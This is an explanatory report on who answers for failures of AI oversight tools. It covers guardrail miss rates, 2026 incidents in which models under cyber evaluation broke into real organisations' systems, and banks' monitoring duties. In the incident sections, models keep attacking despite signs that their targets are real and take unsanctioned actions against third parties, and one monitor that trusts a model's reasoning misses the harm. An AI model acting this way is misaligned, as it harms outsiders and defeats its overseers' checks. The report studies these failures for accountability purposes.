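# Who is accountable when AI oversight tools fail

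## Oversight tools, the firms that sell them and the firms that rely on them

AI oversight tools are products and services that check or limit what an AI system does. The organisation that puts an AI system into use, called the deployer, often buys these tools from an outside vendor and acts on their output. For example, it may release a system that passed a test, or not intervene in a conversation that the tool did not flag. When a tool is wrong, people may be injured or the deployer may break the law, and regulators, courts and the two companies have to work out who is accountable. Similar problems arose before AI for banks that screen payments with purchased software, investors who rely on credit ratings and patients whose implants carry a safety certificate.

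### Monitors, guardrails and evaluations

A monitor watches a running system and raises alerts. Fiddler AI sells one for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own by operating other software. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) says the product traces an agent's decisions, flags made-up answers and drifting behaviour, and creates records that auditors can use. For an alert to stop a problem, someone has to read it in time and have the power to act on it.

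A guardrail screens the inputs or outputs of an AI system and blocks or reroutes some of them. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) discusses a chatbot that gives therapy advice, with a human therapist taking over whenever it produces something on a list of red flags. The software that catches the red flags and hands over the conversation is a guardrail. Some guardrails are little more than word lists, and others are AI systems themselves. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) favours ones that can search the web before they decide, and argues that guardrails need the same scrutiny as the models they guard, with tests in the language and setting where they will be used.

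An evaluation is a test of an AI system, usually before release, whose result others rely on. Dreadnode, another company in Otto's report, runs more than 100 known attack methods against a customer's model or agent and ranks the weaknesses it finds by severity. The attacks include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads. An evaluation's result holds for one version of a system on one date. Percy and d'Avila Garcez point out that developers revise their leading models without announcing a schedule, and they cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that systems often do well in controlled tests and then behave unpredictably in use.

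Many products combine these functions (Fiddler also evaluates agents before they go into service), but the distinction matters when something goes wrong. A failed evaluation has typically passed a system that should have failed, and anyone can reread the report. A monitor or guardrail typically fails by not flagging a harmful case. Its alerts show only what it caught, so they can't be used to work out its miss rate, the share of harmful cases it does not flag. To find the misses, someone has to review cases the tool let through, which means reading many harmless ones when harmful cases are rare.

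### Who supplies them

Nobody has a full list of vendors. The largest public map of the industry is in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated search to collect over 13,000 documents and extracted from them the relationships between about 9,700 organisations. On the map, firms that provide tooling and evaluations surround the large model developers. The map started from 36 of those developers and uses only public documents, so it could easily miss a small guardrail vendor whose contracts are private.

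Specialist startups such as Fiddler and Dreadnode are the most straightforward vendors, selling tools to deployers under contract. Cloud companies offer guardrails alongside the models they host, as Amazon does with Bedrock Guardrails. Software companies also add guardrails to their platforms. Red Hat, for example, bought the startup Chatterbox Labs to build guardrails and monitoring into its AI platform. AI developers are suppliers too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, the system combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain customers' data.

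Non-profits such as METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also examine leading developers' models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions work by each of them on Claude. A bank or hospital that trusts their findings is usually a relying party, someone who acts on a finding without having paid for it, so it has no contract to enforce if the finding is wrong.

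During 2026, companies that make or run AI systems bought or agreed to buy several of the startups. In March OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo and said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo's testing tools. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and operating AI agents. A business that builds agents on Frontier would then test them with a tool that OpenAI owns. In August Anaconda, which sells a platform for developing AI, bought the security and compliance startup Enkrypt AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). In September the legal-AI company Harvey acquired Guardrails AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*, notes that Harvey had by then released its own model. Later that month Beacon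 bought the testing startup Haize Labs to keep its own AI agents from going wrong. Dina (2026), in *'No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500': Haize Labs sold*, reports that Beacon will direct the startup's work toward 45 software companies.

CrowdStrike's purchases of Fiddler and Dreadnode, which it announced in November, fit the pattern less well because its main business is cybersecurity. The reported prices, $400 million and $95 million, suggest that a vendor can sell for a good sum even if the buyer is not an AI developer.

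Ownership changes the incentive. An owner loses sales when its tool reports unfavorably on its product. An independent vendor doesn't have that reason to be lenient, though it too wants to keep its customers. The reports on these deals describe no tool that became laxer after its sale, so the concern is based on the structure of the arrangement rather than a record of harm. The mergers also have advantages. A developer that owns the guardrail can fix it and the model together, and has more money than a startup to pay a claim. A customer with a complaint also deals with one company instead of two that could blame each other.

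### Four things "accountable" can mean

A standard definition in political science comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a regulator, a court or a customer. Under this definition, a party is accountable for an oversight tool's failure if it has to explain the failure to someone who can impose a consequence, such as a penalty, compensation or a ban.

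In ordinary use, being accountable for an oversight tool's failure can mean having to explain the failure, being punished for it, paying for the harm, or having to correct the tool. These burdens can fall on different parties.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) observe in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that an institution may designate someone as accountable who did not directly cause the harm, because that party has the money to pay, can give an explanation or holds a certain place in a hierarchy. Vendors know that their customers have to explain failures even when they are not at fault, and use this to sell their tools. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, promoted Fiddler by arguing that "the model did it" will not satisfy a regulator or a board. On this view, the tool supplies the record, but the customer still has to explain what happened.

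Punishment depends on who has authority over whom. A financial regulator can fine a bank or withdraw its licence, but it may have no power over the company that sold the bank its monitor. Many vendors are outside the regulatory perimeter, the line between firms that a regulator can supervise directly and firms that it cannot. Inside a company, the person punished may have had little say in the matter. Percy and d'Avila Garcez make this complaint about their therapist, who is blamed when things go wrong but has no real power over the system. They compare the therapist to the "driver" of a self-driving car, whose attention fades as trust in the automation grows but who is still liable for a crash.

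The burden of paying for a failure is the easiest one to shift to someone else. An insurer can pay for a failure that it did not cause, cannot explain and will not repair, and a contract can limit what the vendor owes, often to a year's fees. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the phrase "ownership without liability" to describe how software companies kept the rights to their products but used their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what the products did. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, list this practice as one of four barriers to accountability that persist with machine learning. The other three are the large number of people who contribute to any one system, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, and the habit of blaming the computer.

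A deployer can change a setting, put more staff on the alerts or switch to another product, but as a rule only the vendor can retrain a guardrail that misses a certain kind of case. So if a regulator fines one deployer and that deployer cancels its contract, the vendor's other customers are still running a tool with the same fault.

The burdens of explaining a failure, correcting it and paying for it are sometimes separated in practice. After models under test got into outside companies' real systems through a misconfigured environment from the evaluation firm Irregular, its customer Anthropic published the explanation, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and approached the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Conversely, a vendor that quietly ships a better version of its product has corrected the tool but may have explained nothing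 and paid nobody.

### Why the deployer is the easiest party to reach

The deployer acts on the output of a vendor's tool that it often cannot inspect, and it is the party the law can most easily reach. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study that Microsoft helped to fund, attributes the difficulty to how knowledge is divided along the supply chain. Developers know the limitations and typical failures of their models, but not how customers will use them. The regulated firm at the other end of the chain knows how the tool is used, and therefore the consequences of an error, but may not know about weaknesses that someone earlier in the chain has already found.

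Reed and colleagues give three reasons for that ignorance. Suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only from the way several suppliers' components interact, so that it first appears when the firm uses the system. Their analysis concerns AI systems in general, but it closely fits purchased guardrails. The third reason is especially relevant because a filter that worked well with one chatbot may do worse when the deployer changes the chatbot, and neither supplier would have seen the combination.

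Research on particular uses reaches similar conclusions. In recruitment, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes employers who depend on vendors but cannot assess how those vendors trained their models or reduced bias. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) adds that the components of an AI supply chain tend to blend, so even an auditor may be unable to examine one separately. Both papers base their arguments on how such systems are built, and neither measures how often vendors refuse a deployer's request to inspect a tool.

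The law reaches the deployer first because the deployer holds the licence, if the activity needs one, and dealt with the injured person, who may never have heard of the vendor. In IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?*, Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2 predicts that liability will fall on the company using the AI and not necessarily on its provider, since the company collected the data and made promises to customers about it. Sanders is not a lawyer, and his prediction is an informed guess. It agrees with Reed and colleagues, who would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible even after the reforms they propose, while assigning suppliers a share that reflects their knowledge and control.

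There is a good case for leaving the burden on the deployer, which chose the tool, profits from the system, and can ask for test results before it signs. If the law excused every firm that had bought a guardrail, firms would buy the cheapest one. However, Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a machine that fails has never been absolute, and depends on what the owner could foresee and what precautions the owner could take. Much therefore depends on whether the deployer could have discovered the tool's real miss rate at a reasonable cost.

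### An invented example

The following case and its figures are invented. A telehealth company runs an AI assistant that talks to patients. Some patients describe an emergency, often without knowing it is one, so the company has bought a guardrail from a vendor to detect these conversations and pass them to a nurse. The guardrail catches a smaller share of emergencies than the vendor advertises.

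| Fact | Figure |
|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 1,000,000 |
| Conversations a year that describe an emergency | 2,000 |
| Share of emergencies the guardrail catches, as advertised | 98% |
| Share of emergencies the guardrail catches in fact | 95% |
| Vendor's fee | €60,000 a year |
| Limit on the vendor's liability under the contract | €60,000 |
| Missed emergencies that end in an injury | 1 in 60 |
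| Loss from each injury | €300,000 |

The telehealth company is the deployer. When it signs the contract, it knows the advertised rate but has no measurement of the true one. The nurse sees only the conversations the guardrail passes on. The patients have no contract with the vendor and do not know the guardrail exists.

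## Finding out what failed and who controlled it

Suppose one of the telehealth company's patients describes chest pain, the guardrail lets the conversation pass, and the patient has a heart attack that evening. The vendor may have sold a poor detector, or the company's own engineers may have switched it off for some patients. The patient can't tell which happened, and often the company can't either until someone goes through the records.

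### Classifying the failure

The investigator should start with the record of that one conversation and find out whether the guardrail received it, which version of the software screened it, under what settings, and what verdict came back. If there was an alert, the detector worked, and the investigator should look at how the nurse responded. If the guardrail has no entry for the conversation, it was down or nobody had connected it properly. If it screened the conversation and passed it, the investigator should check whether the vendor ever offered to detect that kind of emergency, then whether an earlier version would have given a different verdict. The miss rate comes last, because measuring it requires many conversations.

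| What failed | Evidence that shows it | Who controlled the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A miss within the advertised rate | The number of misses over a period fits the vendor's figure | The deployer, which bought the tool knowing that figure |
| Performance below the advertised rate | More misses than chance explains | The vendor |
| An outage | Gaps in the tool's log, error messages, the vendor's status notices | The vendor or its hosting company |
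| An unannounced update | Version numbers, or a changed verdict on the same conversation | The vendor |
| A wrong configuration | Saved settings and a history of who changed them | Whoever set the tool up, usually the deployer |
| A risk outside the tool's scope | The contract, the documentation and the sales material | The deployer, unless the vendor implied wider coverage |
| An alert nobody acted on | The time of the alert and the time of the response | The deployer |
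| Harm done by the tool itself | Records of what the tool did, such as a message it wrongly blocked | Whoever built or ran the tool |

More than one party controls some of these causes. When a guardrail stops responding, the assistant can keep answering without screening, or it can stop and give patients a phone number. The vendor controls the outage, but the deployer normally chooses what the assistant does during it.

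An unannounced update is hard to prove, because the vendor usually runs the software on its own servers and may not keep the old version. A deployer can detect one by running a fixed set of test conversations through the guardrail every week. A sudden change in the verdicts shows roughly when the update happened.

A wrong setting can disable both an oversight tool and the logs that would help show what it missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such case. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters that Anthropic had built did not run on traffic from the platforms where people outside the company gave feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so anyone looking for dangerous exchanges later had to go back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic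 controlled both the filter and the flag. If a deployer had made the same mistake with a purchased guardrail, it could have argued with the vendor over whether the vendor had documented what the flag did.

When nobody acts on an alert, the deployer is often at fault. Even expert deployers can fail in this way. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised internet access weeks before models in the company's own test environment broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. No outside vendor was involved in that environment. But a vendor can make alerts easy to overlook by producing too many. Suppose the telehealth guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. The nurse would receive about 10,000 false alarms a year on top of 1,900 real ones, so only about one alert in six would be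 an emergency. If the vendor had advertised far fewer false alarms, it would share control over what the nurse overlooked.

All of these checks need records, which companies may have deleted. In US federal courts, a party that reasonably expects litigation must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* explains that this duty can cover the logs of AI agents and evaluations, and that the most severe sanctions apply only to a party that intended to deprive its opponent of the information. If a deployer routinely deletes its guardrail logs after a month and only later learns of an injury, it may have broken no rule but be unable to show who was at fault.

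### Telling bad luck from a bad tool

A company buys a guardrail with an advertised catch rate of 98%. About 2,000 of its patients describe an emergency each year, so it should expect 2,000 × 0.02 = 40 misses. The count will vary by chance from year to year. If each emergency has an independent 2% chance of being missed, the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 6.3, so the count would fall between about 27 and 53 in most years.

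The guardrail in the example missed 100 conversations, 60 more than expected. That difference is more than nine standard deviations, so chance does not explain it. The company could foresee 40 misses when it signed the contract, but the vendor is responsible for explaining the other 60. Nobody can tell which patients were among those 60, because every missed conversation looks the same in the log.

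The vendor might object that misses are not independent. A guardrail that fails to recognise one way of describing a stroke will probably miss every patient who uses it, which makes the yearly count less predictable. If the 2,000 emergencies came in 200 groups of ten, and the guardrail always caught or missed a whole group together, the expected number of misses would still be 40, but the standard deviation would be about 20. A count of 100 would then be three standard deviations above the average, and a guardrail that met its advertised rate would miss that many in fewer than one year in 100. The count would therefore be much weaker evidence than if misses were independent, but it would still be evidence that the guardrail did not meet its advertised rate.

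A vendor would be harder to answer if it said it had measured the 98% on different conversations. Its test cases may have been short, clear and in English, while real patients ramble and often don't know that they are describing an emergency. The same guardrail could then catch 98% in the vendor's tests and 95% in the company's app. Before anyone classifies the failure as underperformance, they need to find out which conversations the vendor used to measure the advertised figure.

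### Why the buyer may never notice

The calculation above assumes that somebody has counted the missed emergencies, which nobody can do from the alerts alone. If the nurse receives alerts for 1,900 genuine emergencies in a year, that could be 95% of 2,000 or 98% of about 1,940.

The obvious remedy is to read a random sample of the conversations that the guardrail did not flag. About one in 10,000 of these contains a missed emergency (100 out of nearly a million).

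| Unflagged conversations read | Misses expected if the guardrail catches 98% | Misses expected if it catches 95% | Chance of finding none at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 4 | 10 | under 0.01% |

A reviewer who read 10,000 conversations handled by the faulty guardrail would expect to find one miss, but more than a third of the time would find none. Finding one would be weak evidence of a fault, because a guardrail that met its advertised rate would also leave at least one miss in about a third of such samples. The company would have to read about 100,000 conversations. If it treated eight or more misses as proof of underperformance, it would detect the faulty guardrail nearly four times in five and wrongly flag a sound one about one time in 20. At two minutes a conversation, the reading would take over 3,300 hours, or nearly two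 years of one person's work.

The company can test the guardrail with much less work by writing 1,000 conversations that describe emergencies and running them through it. A tool that catches 98% should miss about 20 of them, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, and a tool that catches 95% should miss about 50, so the two are easy to tell apart. Invented patients may be clearer than real ones, so the test can overstate how well the guardrail works. A regulator could still reasonably ask why a deployer never ran this test, but would have less reason to ask why it did not read 100,000 chats.

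### Whether a working tool would have prevented the harm

Proving that the guardrail underperformed does not prove that it caused a particular injury. The usual test is what would have happened if the guardrail had worked. If it missed a patient's emergency, this means asking whether a guardrail that met its advertised detection rate would have raised an alert, and whether that alert would have led to help in time.

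In the example, the first answer ranges from a 60% chance that the better guardrail would have caught a given patient's emergency to about 98%. A guardrail with a 98% catch rate would have missed 40 emergencies. If those were the hardest 40, and the actual guardrail missed all of them too, the better one would have caught the other 60 of the 100 that the actual guardrail missed. If the two tools miss unrelated conversations, the better one would have caught about 98 of the 100.

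Now suppose that a prompt call from the nurse prevents the injury in 80% of cases. The chance that a working guardrail would have spared the patient is then between 48% and 78%. Civil courts in many countries ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so the patient could win or lose depending on how much the two tools' mistakes overlap. No one can work out that overlap from averages. Running the patient's actual conversation through a version of the guardrail that performs as advertised would give better evidence.

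The test also shows when the tool's quality did not affect the outcome. If the vendor never offered to detect that kind of emergency, a guardrail that worked perfectly would still have let the conversation through. If the nurse received the alert and ignored it, the guardrail worked. In both cases the investigator has to ask the same question about the deployer's conduct, for example whether a second nurse on the shift would have prevented the injury.

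### The tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers had to carry out this kind of investigation in public after evaluations of their models harmed outsiders. The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester tells a model to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. These exercises measure how dangerous a model could be, so testers run it without some of the safeguards the released version has, which is acceptable only if the model cannot attack real systems.

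Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, built the exercise environment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used, and the developers' models reached real organisations' systems from it. According to Anthropic's July account, Claude's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic wrote that false description and Irregular ran the network, so each controlled part of the mistake.

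Anthropic and Irregular have described the cause differently. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between the two companies, which suggests that each had a different idea of the set-up. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Lahav's account attributes the fault more directly to Irregular's environment.

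Neither version makes clear who was supposed to check that the environment was sealed. Anthropic wrote that validating every internet path beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped, and that both sides could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The contract may have given one of them the job, but ComplexDiscovery notes that the relevant terms are not public. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promises a clearer process for documenting each exercise's set-up and agreeing it with customers, which implies that the earlier process left room for doubt. Irregular also says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, which leaves little time for checking.

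### Who noticed, and who told whom

Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic began looking on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified three incidents the next day. On July 27 it told Irregular and tried to reach the three affected organisations. The two it reached had not detected anything.

In this case, the customer told the vendor that its product had failed. The vendor informed the other developers. OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular notified it on July 29, and Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. This is an advantage of sharing a vendor, because one customer's discovery led to checks for the others.

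The public found out much more slowly. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that on August 7 Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients. Google confirmed only in September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during tests in May. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular then acknowledged that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue and that it had told those concerned in late July. Irregular says it timed its post to follow its customers' statements, out of respect for their processes. Customers reasonably want a say in when such news comes out, but the arrangement left outsiders unable to tell how far the fault had spread.

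It is also unclear who notified some of the victims. Anthropic contacted the victims in its own cases. OpenAI wrote that affected third parties had been notified, without saying who notified them, and Irregular wrote that it had "ensured" they were notified.

### Searching for incidents after the fact

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Claude had got into real systems in six of those runs, which made up three incidents. That is about one run in 23,500, an even lower rate than the telehealth company's rate of missed emergencies in unflagged conversations. If Anthropic had read 1,000 of the runs at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Irregular reports a similar figure, fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and adds that the trouble usually began late in a run, after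 hundreds of steps.

The AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts in its review missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Preparing for an outside investigation by METR helped expose the gap, because staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for it. One transcript showed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outsiders' systems in January 2026.

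Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding all four known incidents is only limited evidence that the search misses few others, since a search that missed one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time. The first stage also discarded 98% of the transcripts, and the second stage could not recover any incidents among them. A deployer that reviews its past conversations after a guardrail fails will face the same difficulty, and should test its search on more than four known cases.

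### The vendor's fault or the model's

Irregular's post attributes the issue to one evaluation scenario, in which the company's engineers had picked a fictional company name that matched a real domain. But Anthropic's July account describes three incidents in three different fictional scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a related objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

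Woodward also noticed that Irregular explains the matching name in several ways. It cites a human oversight, says the real domain was not widely known, and warns that new domains can appear after a test is written. These explanations lead to different judgements. An engineer who skipped a check was careless, but even a careful check might have missed an obscure domain. Repeated checks, one of the remedies Irregular proposes, fit only if the domain was registered after the test was written. Irregular doesn't say in its post which of these happened.

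A larger disagreement is over what the incident shows about the models. Irregular argues that it shows nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour, and Constantin likewise presents it as mainly a supplier management problem. In July Anthropic mostly agreed, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend.

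By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its staff re-ran the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw. When the evidence made it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited the task. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

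Under Anthropic's revision of its July explanation, the incidents had two necessary causes, each controlled by a different company. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environment had been isolated, so Irregular's mistake passes the causation test. But a model that stopped when it found signs that a system was real would also have prevented much of the harm, and Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep the July explanation, which makes its revision more credible than if a critic had proposed it.

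### What the safeguards would have caught

Anthropic also replayed the three main incidents through its own monitors and guardrails, which is the most direct form of the causation test. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. The filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and another set that screens the actions of Anthropic's coding agent would have blocked two.

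A fourth tool, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run has finished, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was a simulation. A monitor that relies on the model's account of events will repeat the model's mistakes, so adding one gives less protection than its average accuracy suggests. Even when such a monitor works, it finds harm that has already happened. It could help victims hear about the harm sooner, but it could not have kept the model out of their systems.

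The developer tested its own tools on a few known cases, so the results can't establish how often the tools would miss something in ordinary traffic. They also leave out false alarms, which matter a great deal in cyber evaluations. Irregular says that existing monitors flag most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking exercise, because the task is to attack things. A tool that raises few false alarms on a customer-service chatbot could therefore be nearly useless for monitoring a cyber evaluation. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved this problem before it offered testing services.

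Anthropic had deliberately left the safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them. Showing that the safeguards would have worked therefore does not show that anyone was at fault for omitting them. The testers needed another barrier in their place, and everyone involved thought the sealed network was that barrier.

### When the internet access was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a superficially similar incident in the same weeks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers an exercise in which the institute ran seven models through simulated networks 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that some actions had limited effects and that harm was sometimes only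 narrowly avoided.

Here AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters. It also sealed the agents off from its own internal systems, and that barrier held, but there was no limit on how they could use the internet. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but included no instructions on how they could use the open internet.

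A check that the environment matched its specification would have caught Irregular's mistake but not AISI's, because AISI's specification was itself at fault. The institute says it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It controlled the decision, the environment and the instructions, so responsibility is easier to assign than in the Irregular case. The models' developers still have to account for how their models behaved.

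AISI is less sure what would have prevented the actions. In some runs, a badly written task led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the exercise. But agents also went outside it in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so a better prompt would probably not have been enough.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed it on July 28, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine, and contained it within about an hour. Detection took three days because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation itself. AISI contacted the affected parties, including GitHub, the software-sharing site the agents had used, and told OpenAI on August 3. It also published the number of incidents and the models involved, which Irregular did not. The comparison is a little unfair to Irregular, because AISI is a public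 body and has no competing customers whose announcements it must wait for, but it shows how much an evaluator can disclose within weeks.

### The consequences so far

Irregular immediately faced a pause in the affected tests, the cost of repairs and public criticism. It has kept at least some of its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both thanked the company in their reports and said they looked forward to working with it further. Neither report mentions a penalty for Irregular or compensation for the organisations whose systems the models entered.

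Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate for an initial eight weeks, during which Anthropic employees may share confidential information. It has also set requirements outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees the scope, isolation and monitoring of outside tests. Other evaluators checked their own records. METR (2026), for example, reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations.

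AISI disabled all its users' access to the tested models on the day of the discovery and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, and it plans to have METR review the incident. These are serious steps, but AISI chose most of them itself.

Legal consequences have been slower to appear. In mid-August The Record noted that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. By then, neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had notified regulators or whether any victims were considering legal action. US state officials have concentrated on OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in. Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*), and California has sued (IBTimes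 UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

An organisation that wanted compensation for a break-in during Irregular's tests would have a harder case to prepare. It would have to show how much of the cause lay with the company that left the network open and how much with the company that supplied the model. Those two companies hold the contract, the network logs and most of the transcripts.

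## Duties a regulated firm keeps when it buys a monitoring tool

If a bank's automated monitor fails, the supervisor holds the bank responsible, whoever made the software. The law requires banks to look for money laundering, sanctioned customers and market abuse, and banks do much of this with automated monitors, a type of RegTech (software that regulated firms use to meet legal duties). Banking supervisors settled the question of responsibility years ago, but when Irregular's test network turned out to be open to the internet, no regulator had decided which company would answer for it.

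### Outsourcing the task but not the duty

The main EU rule is in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the technology that banks, insurers and investment firms depend on. Article 28, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reprints in *Chapter V*, requires firms that use outside technology services to "remain fully responsible for compliance with, and the discharge of, all obligations" under DORA and financial services law.

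One supplier told a financial firm that a different EU cybersecurity law already covered it, and questioned whether it had to accept DORA's contract terms and requests for information. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, answered that financial firms cannot delegate their DORA obligations, and pointed to DORA's provision on audit and access rights. A bank therefore has a legal basis for demanding to inspect a critical supplier's tool, while the telehealth company in the invented example would have to negotiate for that right.

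The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, is stricter still. Article 18, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Outsourcing*, allows a firm to hand tasks to a service provider once it has notified its supervisor, but the firm stays "fully liable for any action, whether an act of commission or omission". Missing a suspicious payment is an omission, so a bank could not defend itself by showing that the provider made the mistake. Lawyers may still argue over whether a bank has outsourced a task if it licenses a monitor and runs it with its own staff.

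The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a similar outsourcing rule: a firm that outsources a critical function "remains fully responsible" for its regulatory obligations. The FCA also considers whether a firm followed the financial sector's own guidance on money laundering. A passage of that guidance quoted in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Metro Bank states that "Firms should understand the workings and rationale of an automated system", and should understand why it raises the alerts it does. This is a reasonable requirement for software that applies a list of rules, such as flagging cash deposits over a certain size, but it is much harder to meet with a guardrail that is itself an AI model, because even the vendor may be unable to explain a particular verdict.

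US banking agencies took the same position in joint guidance in June 2023, writing that a bank's use of third parties "does not diminish its responsibility" to comply with the law. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) relies on a more general rule for brokers and dealers in futures and swaps. Regulation 166.3 requires a firm to "diligently supervise" its business. The rule does not mention software, but the CFTC has used it to punish a firm whose software received incomplete data.

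### Four monitors that failed for years

The cases below come from regulators' notices and facts a bank agreed with its regulator. In each, a monitor missed a large part of what it was supposed to check, and nobody fixed the problem for nearly three years or longer.

| Bank | Fault | Duration | What the monitor missed | Who found it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro Bank (UK) | Records of some new accounts never reached the monitor | June 2016 to July 2019 | Over 60 million transactions worth £51 billion, including some lost to other data faults | The bank, while testing an upgrade | £16.7 million |
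| Starling Bank (UK) | The monitor compared customers with only 39 of the 3,088 names on the UK sanctions list | July 2017 to January 2023 | Matches with the other 99% of the list | The bank, in an internal review | £29 million, which also covers accounts opened in breach of an FCA restriction |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Reporting software did not look for a new transaction code | November 2012 to September 2015 | 53,506 reports of large cash deposits | The bank, after its regulator asked about two missing reports | A$700 million, which also covers other breaches |
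| JPMorgan (US) | Data feeds from trading venues were incomplete | At least 2014 to 2021 | Billions of order messages, including over 99% of those on one US market | The bank, while connecting a new exchange | About $448 million from three regulators |

Metro's monitor accepted transactions only for accounts it had a record of. If a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, a mismatch in timestamps kept the account record out of the data feed. The monitor then rejected the customer's transactions and put them in a "Bad Data" folder, and no one was assigned to deal with them. The monitor rejected 1,352,665 transaction records in July 2019, the month of the repair, and 438 in August.

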